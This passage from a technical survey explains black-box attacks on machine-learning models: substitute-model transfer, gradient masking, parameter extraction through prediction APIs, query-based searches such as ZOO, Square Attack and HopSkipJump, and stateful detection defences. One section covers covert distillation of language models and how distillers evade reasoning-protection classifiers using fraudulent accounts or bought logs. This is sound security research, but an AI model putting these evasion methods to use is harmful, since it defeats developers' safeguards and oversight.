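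The change to the images is also large enough to see easily, since at ε = 0.3 every pixel can move by almost a third of the range between black and white. In a test on a digit network that the researchers had trained locally, halving ε from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced the transfer rate from 85 to 22 per cent. For the traffic signs, ε has a different meaning, because the researchers had divided the pixel values by their standard deviation.

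Any wrong label counted as a success. As ε grew, MetaMind's network classified most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s, whatever they had been. At ε = 0.25, it classified 89 per cent of the altered 3s as 8s. An attacker who needed a particular wrong label could not expect similar success rates from this method.

The hosted classifiers also misclassified ordinary digits, about 5 per cent of the time for MetaMind and 8 per cent for Amazon and Google. These errors would count as successes even if the attack changed nothing, but they account for only a small part of the reported success rates.

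Papernot and colleagues concluded that the choice of substitute architecture has a limited effect, but their results can be read differently. In one comparison at ε = 0.4, attack success against a local oracle ranged from 43 to 76 per cent across nine substitute architectures. The best result came from the substitute with the same architecture as the oracle, and the three without convolutional layers were among the four worst. The gap narrowed at higher ε, where substitutes with a different architecture from the oracle levelled off between 72 and 80 per cent. An attacker who can guess the right general type of network has an advantage, but the attack can still work if the guess is wrong.

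### Gradient masking

A substitute also gets around some defences that make a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues call this effect gradient masking.

For example, suppose the defender multiplies all the weights of the three-input classifier by 100. Every score keeps its sign, so every label stays the same. But the score of the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.5) rises from 0.3 to 30, and the probability of +1 comes so close to 1 that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The calculated gradient of the loss is then zero, which gives the fast gradient sign method no direction in which to change the input. The adversarial example (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) still works, and an attacker can still find it by training a substitute on the labels, which haven't changed.

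Defensive distillation, a more elaborate defence that Papernot and other researchers had proposed earlier, trains a network on the class probabilities produced by another network, softened by a setting called the temperature. Papernot and colleagues tested digit-recognition networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The distilled networks withstood the fast gradient sign method when the attacker applied it to them directly, but examples built on an undistilled substitute succeeded at every temperature. According to the researchers, this happens because distillation flattens the gradients around the training points, while the substitute keeps the gradients the attack needs.

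Adversarial training gave a more mixed result. On Google's service, the researchers could only approximate it by periodically adding a large batch of adversarial examples, and the attack still succeeded on every altered digit after six rounds. They then used proper adversarial training on a local network, with fast gradient sign examples.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success of examples built on the oracle itself | Success of examples built on the substitute |
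|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the two rows with training at ε = 0.15, the attack through a substitute does better than the direct attack, which uses the oracle's gradients. Access to those gradients can't make an attacker weaker, since an attacker who has it could also train a substitute. The direct attack's low figures therefore come partly from misleading gradients, and a defender who tested only that attack would overestimate the network's robustness.

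Training at ε = 0.3 removed most of the network's vulnerability to changes of that size. Even at 0.4, the attack through the substitute succeeded only about a tenth of the time. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against larger changes makes a model more robust, whereas training against very small ones only masks its gradients. However, the attacks used the same single-step method that had generated the training examples, so the 1.31 per cent doesn't show how well the network would resist an attack that takes many steps, like the one Mądry and colleagues used.

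### Recovering the parameters

A substitute of this kind imitates the oracle only well enough to find the oracle's mistakes. Other attackers want an accurate copy, for instance so they can stop paying a company that charges for each query. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied this goal, known as model extraction, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*.

Their strongest attacks use the confidence scores that many services returned alongside the label. For a logistic regression with two classes, the confidence p satisfies

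ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β

where w is the list of weights and β (beta) is the offset. The attacker chose x and can see p, so each query gives a linear equation in the unknown parameters. With d inputs there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 independent queries are enough to solve for all of them.

If the model has two input features, three queries are enough to recover it. If the confidence at (0, 0) is 0.622, the left-hand side is 0.5, so β = 0.5. A confidence of 0.924 at (1, 0) gives w₁ + β = 2.5, so w₁ = 2. A confidence of 0.076 at (0, 1) gives w₂ + β = −2.5, so w₂ = −3. The attacker now has all the model's parameters, regardless of how much data its owner used to train it.

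Tramèr and colleagues copied a classifier for the ten digits, hosted by Amazon, with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. As in the attack on MetaMind, the researchers had trained the target in their own account. For binary logistic regressions in local tests, the attack needed 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time.

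Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations have no direct solution. The attacker has to search for parameters that reproduce the observed confidences, and may end up with an imperfect copy. For a network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96 per cent of test inputs. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that equation solving takes one to four queries per parameter and requires the attacker to know the architecture.

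The survey also notes that the queries need not be real or meaningful inputs. Random queries are useful when the model returns confidence scores, because every score constrains the parameters, wherever the input lies. A label alone shows only which side of a boundary the input is on, so it is most informative when the input is close to that boundary.

A service could therefore return only labels. Tramèr and colleagues tested this defence and still produced copies that agreed with the target on more than 99 per cent of inputs for several kinds of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* compares the 108,200 label queries they used to copy a network with 2,225 parameters to the 2,000 queries used to train its substitutes, which had over 100,000 parameters. This comparison overstates the substitutes' advantage, because they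 agreed with their oracles far less often than the copies did, but it does show that an attacker who only wants a model to make mistakes can imitate it roughly with far fewer queries.

An accurate copy can also help with attacks that need white-box access. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face classifier covering 40 people with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces from its training data. They estimate that reconstructing all 40 faces through the interface would have taken about 20 times as many queries.

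### Copying language models by distillation

Large language models have billions of parameters, so an attack that needs at least one query per parameter isn't practical against them. Developers who want to copy such a model instead use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The aim is to transfer the teacher's skills, unlike in defensive distillation, which uses the same idea for a different purpose. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is contentious.

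The procedure resembles substitute training because in both cases the attacker chooses inputs and learns from the target's answers. But a language model's answer contains much more information than a class label, since one query can return a working program, a graded essay, or the reasoning behind a solution.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models in this way (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses against set criteria, which provides a signal for training another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly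 half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The totals come to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues warned that attackers could hide their queries by spreading them among colluding users. Commercial resellers now do this on a large scale. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. To find such campaigns, the company looks for similar prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts.

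These figures come from Anthropic, which is accusing its competitors. It attributes the campaigns to the three developers based on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Other American developers have made similar complaints. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese developers had moved from collecting reasoning to pipelines that also generate and clean synthetic data, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September 2026 OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in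 *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Chinese documents suggest that the practice is widespread, though they don't settle the individual accusations. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, and companies building software to automate the collection of training data. According to the report, distillation is not in itself illegal. It can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller system that costs less to run. Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property.

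Developers have responded mainly by protecting their models' reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new measures had reduced the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this estimate refers to reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text in a model's reasoning. Final answers remain available to anyone with an account. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes some of the measures, including two classifiers that recognise attempts to extract reasoning and a rule that stops older, less protected models from reading reasoning produced by newer ones.

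OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* summarises OpenAI's own results, published in November. In an internal test, six models made automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request, adapting them to the responses. They succeeded 54 per cent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

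Another of OpenAI's experiments raises doubts about how well this protection works. The company trained two copies of a student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDIARIO, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it was ahead only when both copies could use the most computing power tested, and it fell behind when they had less. OpenAI still takes the results as a sign that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. Hiding the reasoning, like removing confidence scores in 2016, reduces what each query reveals but still leaves the attacker with outputs to learn from.

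KultureGeek notes that no independent audit supports Anthropic's figures. A drop on one company's platform also doesn't show that distillers have given up, since they can switch to another provider. Unconfirmed reports in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) allege that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. Developers can also buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A developer who trains on these logs doesn't need to query the teacher, so the teacher's owner has no suspicious account to find.

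## Searching for an adversarial example through queries alone

An adversarial example built on a substitute may not carry over to the oracle. The attacker can instead search on the oracle itself, sending slightly changed images and using each answer to choose the next change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches in *ZOO* on a network that classifies MNIST digits. Fast gradient sign examples from a substitute fooled the network in 40.6 per cent of attempts when any wrong label would do, and in 7.5 per cent when the attacker wanted a particular one. Direct search succeeded in 100 and 98.9 per cent of attempts, respectively.

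The substitute was much faster, though. After six minutes of training, it produced each example in about two milliseconds, while the search had to start again for every image and took over a minute each time.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the oracle returns a probability for every class, the attacker can combine them into one number, f(x), that falls as the attack gets closer to success. For an untargeted attack, ZOO (zeroth order optimisation) defines f(x) as the logarithm of the correct class's probability minus the logarithm of the highest other probability. The logarithms help because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. ZOO minimises a weighted sum of f(x) and the squared L2 distance from the original image.

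To do that, the attacker needs the slope of f for each pixel. If eᵢ is a change of 1 in pixel i and none elsewhere, then for a small h

f(x + h·eᵢ) = f(x) + h·gᵢ + ½h²·cᵢ + …

f(x − h·eᵢ) = f(x) − h·gᵢ + ½h²·cᵢ − …

where gᵢ is the slope and cᵢ the curvature. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels f(x) and the curvature, which leaves

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

with an error that shrinks in proportion to h².

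For example, the function f(a, b) = a³ + 2ab has the gradient (5, 2) at the point (1, 1). With h = 0.1, the two queries for a return f(1.1, 1) = 3.531 and f(0.9, 1) = 2.529, and dividing their difference by 0.2 gives 5.01. The two queries for b return 3.2 and 2.8, which gives 2. The four queries therefore estimate the gradient as (5.01, 2), without any knowledge of the formula.

Estimating a gradient this way requires two queries for each colour value in the image. Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 colour values as input, so a single gradient requires 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

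ZOO therefore estimates slopes for only 128 randomly chosen values in each iteration, rather than the full gradient, and updates only those values. For large images, it also searches over a coarse 32 × 32 pattern, which it enlarges to cover the picture. On 150 ImageNet images, this fooled Inception-v3 in 88.9 per cent of attempts, with an average L2 change of 1.20, about three times that of a white-box attack. Each attempt could use up to 384,000 queries (1,500 iterations × 128 values × 2 queries per value). In a harder test, Chen and colleagues made the network label a bagel as a grand piano. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries.

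These researchers ran the target on their own hardware, where queries are free, but commercial services charge for them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Clarifai, whose filter for indecent images cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the queries for the bagel would have cost more than $9,000.

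### Random directions and random squares

Ilyas and colleagues change all the pixels at once. They draw a list u of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, one per colour value, and query the image with a small multiple of u added and then subtracted. Averaging over n such directions gives the estimate

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where F is the probability of the class the attacker wants and σ (sigma) sets the size of the change.

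The earlier function illustrates this with σ = 0.1 and two simple directions instead of Gaussian ones. Along (1, −1), the queries return 3.311 and 2.709, so the slope is 3.01 and the estimate is (3.01, −3.01). Along (1, 1), they return 3.751 and 2.349, so the estimate is (7.01, 7.01). Each estimate is poor by itself, but their average is (5.01, 2.00).

That took four queries, no fewer than before, but the attacker can save queries by stopping early. A small step along even one of these rough estimates raises the function, unless the function is exactly level along that random direction. For an image with 268,203 colour values, the attacker can average a modest number of directions, take a step, and start again from the new image.

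Ilyas and colleagues tested this on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images, a randomly chosen target class for each, and an L∞ limit of 0.05 (about 13 levels out of 255). They succeeded in 99.2 per cent of cases, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about $22 at Clarifai's price. When the model returned only the top label and its probability, the target class was usually missing from the output at first, so the attack started from an image of the target class and gradually blended in the original image while keeping the target as the top label. In this setting, the median rose to 49,624 queries and the success rate fell to 93.6 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues also carried out a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for at most ten classes.

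An attacker can also search without estimating a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting the colours by the full limit ε in a random direction. It then repeatedly picks a square at random, resets the change inside it to plus or minus ε for each colour channel, and makes one query. It keeps the new square only if the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival has shrunk. On an image 224 pixels wide, the first squares are 50 pixels across, and they get smaller as the search goes on.

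Square perturbations work well against convolutional networks because these networks apply small square filters across the image, and a perturbation changes a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole input. A 6 × 6 block of pixels fully covers a 3 × 3 filter at 16 positions, while a 2 × 18 strip of the same area cannot cover it at any position. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, attacks using squares with one sign per colour channel needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for attacks that changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs.

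The median was 11 queries on ResNet-50 and 1 on a third network, VGG-16-BN, so the initial stripes alone fooled VGG-16-BN on at least half the images. These attacks were untargeted, unlike those of Ilyas and colleagues.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes, but they limited the L2 change instead, to 2.5. Projected gradient descent, with full access to the network and 100 restarts, reduced its accuracy to 36 per cent, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4 per cent.

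### When the model returns only a label

Without scores, the difference formula almost always gives zero, because such a small change rarely alters the label. Ilyas and colleagues instead added random noise to the current image many times, measured how well it kept the target label, and used the result in place of the missing score. They reached 90 per cent success on 100 images, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million, which would cost about $6,500 at Clarifai's price. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019, according to *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019). At that rate, the median image would take 25 hours.

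Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had already found a way to use labels directly. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets "wrong", such as random noise or, for a targeted attack, a real picture of the target class. It then moves towards the original image without letting the label change back:

1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
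2. If the image still has a wrong label, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back and draw another step.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. The boundary between labels is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all sideways steps should leave the input with the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long. The search ends when the attack can get no closer to the original input.

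The final images were about as close to their originals as those from white-box attacks. Defensive distillation made little difference on MNIST. But on ResNet-50 the attack needed 1.2 million queries on average to finish, although the change became nearly invisible much sooner. Brendel and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's models for recognising brands and celebrities, which they found harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Some of the altered images had slightly noticeable noise. They showed ten examples and gave no success rate.

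Besides incurring a fee, some queries can put the attacker's account at risk. Suppose a service uses the model to screen uploads for prohibited images, and the attacker wants one to pass as harmless. Each time a sideways step crosses back over the boundary, the service labels the upload as prohibited. A full run of Boundary Attack could produce hundreds of thousands of these uploads, and a service might suspend an account after far fewer.

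HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, makes use of the steps that Boundary Attack throws away. It first uses binary search to find the boundary, repeatedly testing the midpoint between a misclassified image and the original. From a point x on the boundary it tries B random directions u of length 1 and computes

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu) · u

where δ (delta) is a small distance and φ (phi) is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Directions that lead into the wrong-label region count as they are, and the others count in reverse. The average points roughly straight away from the boundary.

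In two dimensions, suppose the label is wrong wherever 2a + b is positive, with a and b measured from x. The true direction is (2, 1). Four queries might give these results:

| Direction u | 2a + b | Label | Contribution φ·u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | wrong | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | wrong | (0, 1) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | right | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | right | (1, 0) |

The average contribution is (0.6, 0.2), only 8 degrees from the true direction. The binary search comes first because, far from the boundary, all four labels would have been the same and the average would have depended only on the random draw.

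The attack then jumps in the estimated direction, halving the jump until the model mislabels the new point. It uses another binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original on ResNet-50.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
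| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

A distance of 0.84, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about half a level out of 255. Targeted attacks still needed many queries, and even with 25,000, HopSkipJump could not match white-box targeted attacks on ImageNet.

### Comparing the attacks

These results on ImageNet classifiers date from 2017 to 2019.

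| Attack | Access | Goal and model | Median queries | Limit on the change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All scores | Untargeted, Inception-v3 | Not reported, at most about 384,000 | None, average L2 of 1.20 | 88.9% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Targeted, Inception-v3 | 11,550 | L∞ of 0.05 | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Targeted, Inception-v3 | 49,624 | L∞ of 0.05 | 93.6% |
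| Ilyas and colleagues | Label only | Targeted, Inception-v3 | 2.7 million | L∞ of 0.05 | 90% |
| Square Attack | All scores | Untargeted, Inception-v3 | 24 | L∞ of 0.05 | 99.7% |
| Square Attack | All scores | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | 11 | L∞ of 0.05 | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | Label only | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | Not reported, average of 1.2 million | None | Not reported |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | Fixed at 5,000 | None, median L∞ of 0.017 | Not reported |

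Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start from an image that is already misclassified, so their success rates mean little without a limit on the distance from the original image. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median L∞ distance was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000, so half its images came within 0.05 at some point between those two counts. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries for the same limit. By this rough comparison, hiding the model's scores multiplied the queries needed for an untargeted attack by perhaps a few hundred, though the two teams used different images.

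A weak attack can also look efficient by its average query count, because researchers usually count only the successful attempts. In tests on Inception-v3 with an L2 limit on the perturbation, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries but failed on 35.5 per cent of images, while Square Attack averaged 1,100 and failed on 7.1 per cent. On the images that every tested attack could solve, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647.

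Later label-only attacks use fewer queries by assuming more about the boundary or measuring it less exactly. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses three of them. SurFree treats the boundary as flat and uses geometry to choose where to search next. RayS searches for the nearest boundary among a finite set of directions, and ADBA only approximates the boundary's position. Research on targeted attacks continues, for example in *GuidedRay* (2026).

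Other researchers have returned to substitute models, but use them to support the query search. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes attacks that use surrogate or generative models to learn which changes are likely to work, then use queries to adapt those changes to the target. Their query counts don't include the work of training the extra models.

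### Defences that compare queries

A service can make score-based attacks harder by adding randomness to its model. Brendel and colleagues point out that this badly disturbs estimates that depend on tiny differences between scores. To defend against label-only attacks as well, the service can check incoming queries for the many near-copies of one image that a search sends.

Stateful Detection, an early defence of this kind, uses an encoder to turn each query into a representation and measures its distance from those of earlier queries by the same account. According to *Blacklight* (2020), the encoder is difficult to train, so the defence had only been run on small datasets, and a persistent attacker can evade it by using several accounts. Blacklight instead computes a set of short fingerprints for each query and compares them with those of past queries from all accounts. If too many match,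 it rejects the query. Blacklight's designers expected to empty its finite store of fingerprints about once a day.

Blacklight, a stateful defence, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0 per cent, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). Stateful defences can also catch substitute training, because Jacobian-based augmentation makes each new query by slightly changing an old one.

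Stateful defences have not held up well against attackers who know about them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also got past Blacklight. These defences still stop attacks that don't try to avoid them.

Harmless users can also send similar images, such as consecutive stills from a security camera. These may look like an attack, and a stricter threshold would flag more of them. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the weakness against adaptive attackers to comparing queries one pair at a time. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* also checks the model's outputs for runs of queries in which two classes stay almost equally likely. An attacker following the boundary produces such runs constantly,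 but camera stills rarely would.

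## Why small changes move representations and carry over between models

An attacker can give a picture of a car the representation of a dog by changing each colour value by at most 10 levels out of 255. This works partly because many tiny changes can add up, as they do in the fast gradient sign method.

### The arithmetic of many dimensions

Caffenet takes n = 154,587 colour values as input. Suppose one activation is a weighted sum of them, and every weight is either +1/√n or −1/√n. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit of 10 levels is about 0.039. If every colour value moves by that much in the direction that raises the activation, the total rise is

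n × 0.039 × (1/√n) = 0.039 × √n ≈ 15.4

If each value moves by the same amount but in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then about 0.04, so the worst direction is almost 400 times as effective as random noise of the same size.

The advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The largest possible shift falls to 1.1 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and to 2.2 for a CIFAR10 photograph, which has 3,072 colour values. This may partly explain why Sabour and colleagues often needed visible changes to imitate a guide on those two datasets.

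The calculation applies the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues to an activation inside the network. If that explanation were complete, an attacker could replace the network with a linear approximation and still build good feature adversaries. Sabour and colleagues tried this, using

φ(I) ≈ φ(Is) + J(I − Is)

where J is the Jacobian at the source image Is. They searched for the permitted image whose approximate representation was closest to the guide's, then measured where the real network placed it. At FC7, these images never got closer than about 80 per cent of the starting distance, so the linear attack closed at most a fifth of the gap. The full attack closes 88 per cent of it with δ = 10.

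A network with two inputs shows how the linear approximation can fail. Both inputs start at 0 and can rise by up to 1. The activations are a = x₁ and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), and the guide's representation is (1, 1). At the start b is 0, and a tiny change to either input leaves it at 0, so the approximation treats b as a constant. The linear attack therefore raises x₁ to 1, leaves x₂ at 0, and produces the representation (1, 0.5). An optimiser that recomputes the gradient at every step also begins by raising x₁, but b becomes positive once x₁ passes 0.5. The gradient with respect to x₂ is then nonzero, so the optimiser can raise x₂ as well and reach (1, 1) exactly.

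Real feature adversaries switch on many units that are off for the source, which plausibly explains why the linear attack fails. This failure is weaker evidence against the linear explanation of ordinary adversarial examples. Changing a label is much less demanding than matching a representation, so a network could easily be linear enough for the first task but not the second.

Attacks that aim at a label also move the representation, though less precisely. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared representations at the last convolutional layer. Many adversarial images were far from the real images of their original class, and the great majority were closer to the target class than the original and target classes usually are to each other.

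### Networks with random weights

Sabour and colleagues also tested whether training causes the weakness by attacking untrained copies of Caffenet. One copy had random weights from the distribution used to initialise the network. Another had such weights made orthonormal, so that the weight vectors were at right angles to each other and had length 1. The table gives the average share of the starting distance that remained after the attack.

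| Layer | Limit δ | Trained | Orthonormal random | Ordinary random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Conv2 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Norm2 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Norm2 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| FC7 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| FC7 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| FC7 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At FC7, the orthonormal network is as easy to attack as the trained one. A network with ordinary random weights is somewhat harder to attack when the perturbation limit δ is small, but this resistance disappears by δ = 25. Training therefore isn't necessary for the attack to work, and Sabour and colleagues suggested that the architecture may be an important cause of the vulnerability.

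The comparison is limited because an untrained network hasn't learned to distinguish dogs from cars. An altered car with a dog's representation is a mistake only in a trained network, which is supposed to place dogs and cars in different regions. The ratios also leave out how far apart the two representations were at the start, which could differ greatly between the networks.

### Gradients that partly agree

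An attacker who builds an adversarial example on a substitute model usually follows that model's gradient. If the victim's gradient were unrelated, the change would affect the victim about as little as random noise. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* therefore applied a chi-square test to the signs of the two gradients, comparing how often they coincide with how often they would coincide by chance.

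For each pixel, let p be the share of images on which the substitute's gradient is positive, q the share on which the oracle's is positive, and r the share on which both are. If the signs are independent, r should be close to p × q. Over N images, the test adds up the discrepancies at every pixel:

χ² = Σ (rN − pqN)² / (pqN)

Two sets of random signs scored 596. The substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, so chance can't explain the relationship.

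These enormous scores may reflect only modest agreement between the networks. Suppose there are 10,000 digits, every sign is positive half the time, and the two networks agree 60 per cent of the time at each of the 784 pixels. Then r is 0.3, each pixel contributes (3,000 − 2,500)² / 2,500 = 100, and the total is 78,400, well within the range of the substitutes' scores.

Agreement of 60 per cent is enough for an attacker. If all the weights have the same size, 60 per cent of the pixels push the victim's score the way the attacker wants and 40 per cent push it back, which leaves a fifth of the largest possible shift. In the Caffenet example, that shift is about 3.1, nearly 80 times the effect of random noise.

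In the experiment, agreement was strongest near the centre of the image, where the digits are, and increased as the substitute trained. Substitutes whose examples transferred less well also agreed with the oracle on fewer pixels. The paper presents the test as an intuition about transfer and leaves a formal treatment to later work.

A result on large photographs seems to conflict with this. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied five ImageNet networks and found that their gradients were roughly perpendicular to each other. They took this as evidence against the idea that adversarial changes transfer because they line up with every model's weights. They pointed instead to the boundaries between classes, which lie in similar places in different networks.

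The two findings are easier to reconcile in high dimensions, where gradients can be nearly orthogonal and still overlap enough for some transfer. Two random directions in a space of 154,587 colour values typically have a cosine of about 0.0025. A cosine of 0.05 would look like a right angle on most plots, but a change with that much overlap would still shift the earlier activation by about 0.8, some 20 times as much as random noise would.

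Liu and colleagues also show that adversarial examples need more visible changes to transfer well. They built untargeted examples on one network with an average change of about 23 levels per colour value (as a root mean square), and each of the other networks misclassified between 61 and 95 per cent of them. Changes of less than 2 levels were enough to fool the network the examples were built on, but rarely fooled the others.

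### Transfer between different kinds of model

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) studied five kinds of model trained on MNIST: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the most similar training examples. Its output and a decision tree's change in jumps, so neither has a gradient to share with other models.

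They first tested transfer between models of the same kind by splitting the training digits into five separate sets of 10,000 and training one model of each kind on each set. With ε = 0.3, more than 94 per cent of the examples built on one logistic regression fooled another, and at least 49 per cent transferred between neural networks. Training on separate data therefore gave these two kinds of model little protection. The other three kinds were more resistant.

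They then trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 digits and tested each model on the adversarial examples built on every model. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43 per cent of the examples built on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42 per cent. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82 and 38.27 per cent depending on which model the examples were built on. An ensemble of all five models, which outputs the most common prediction, misclassified up to 44.14 per cent.

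These rates aren't all comparable. Papernot and colleagues matched the average size of the change for most of the attacks, at about 11.5 per cent, but their attack on decision trees changed the digits by only about 1 per cent, so examples built on a tree had less effect on other models. The results show that a victim model without a usable gradient can still be vulnerable to examples from a model that has one, so shared gradients can't be the whole reason for transfer. All the models did share the same task and kind of data.

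### Why the guide's class rarely transfers

Just over half of the altered images that Sabour and colleagues built on one network also fooled other networks, but those networks seldom assigned them to the guide image's class. The alteration damages what several networks recognise in the source image, but it mostly imitates the guide image only on the network it was built on.

Two networks can solve the same task with differently arranged representations. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) analyse an idealised pair. The first network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is its list of final weights. The second has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and final weights that make its output match the first network's for every input. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on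 both outputs.

An attacker might instead add a vector δ directly to the activations. The effect is w · δ on the first network and w · Qδ on the second, and the two generally differ. If Q is a random rotation and the representation has H dimensions, the expected size of the second effect is about √(2/(πH)) of the first. For the 4,096 dimensions of FC7, that is 1.2 per cent, and the second effect is as likely to help the victim as to harm it.

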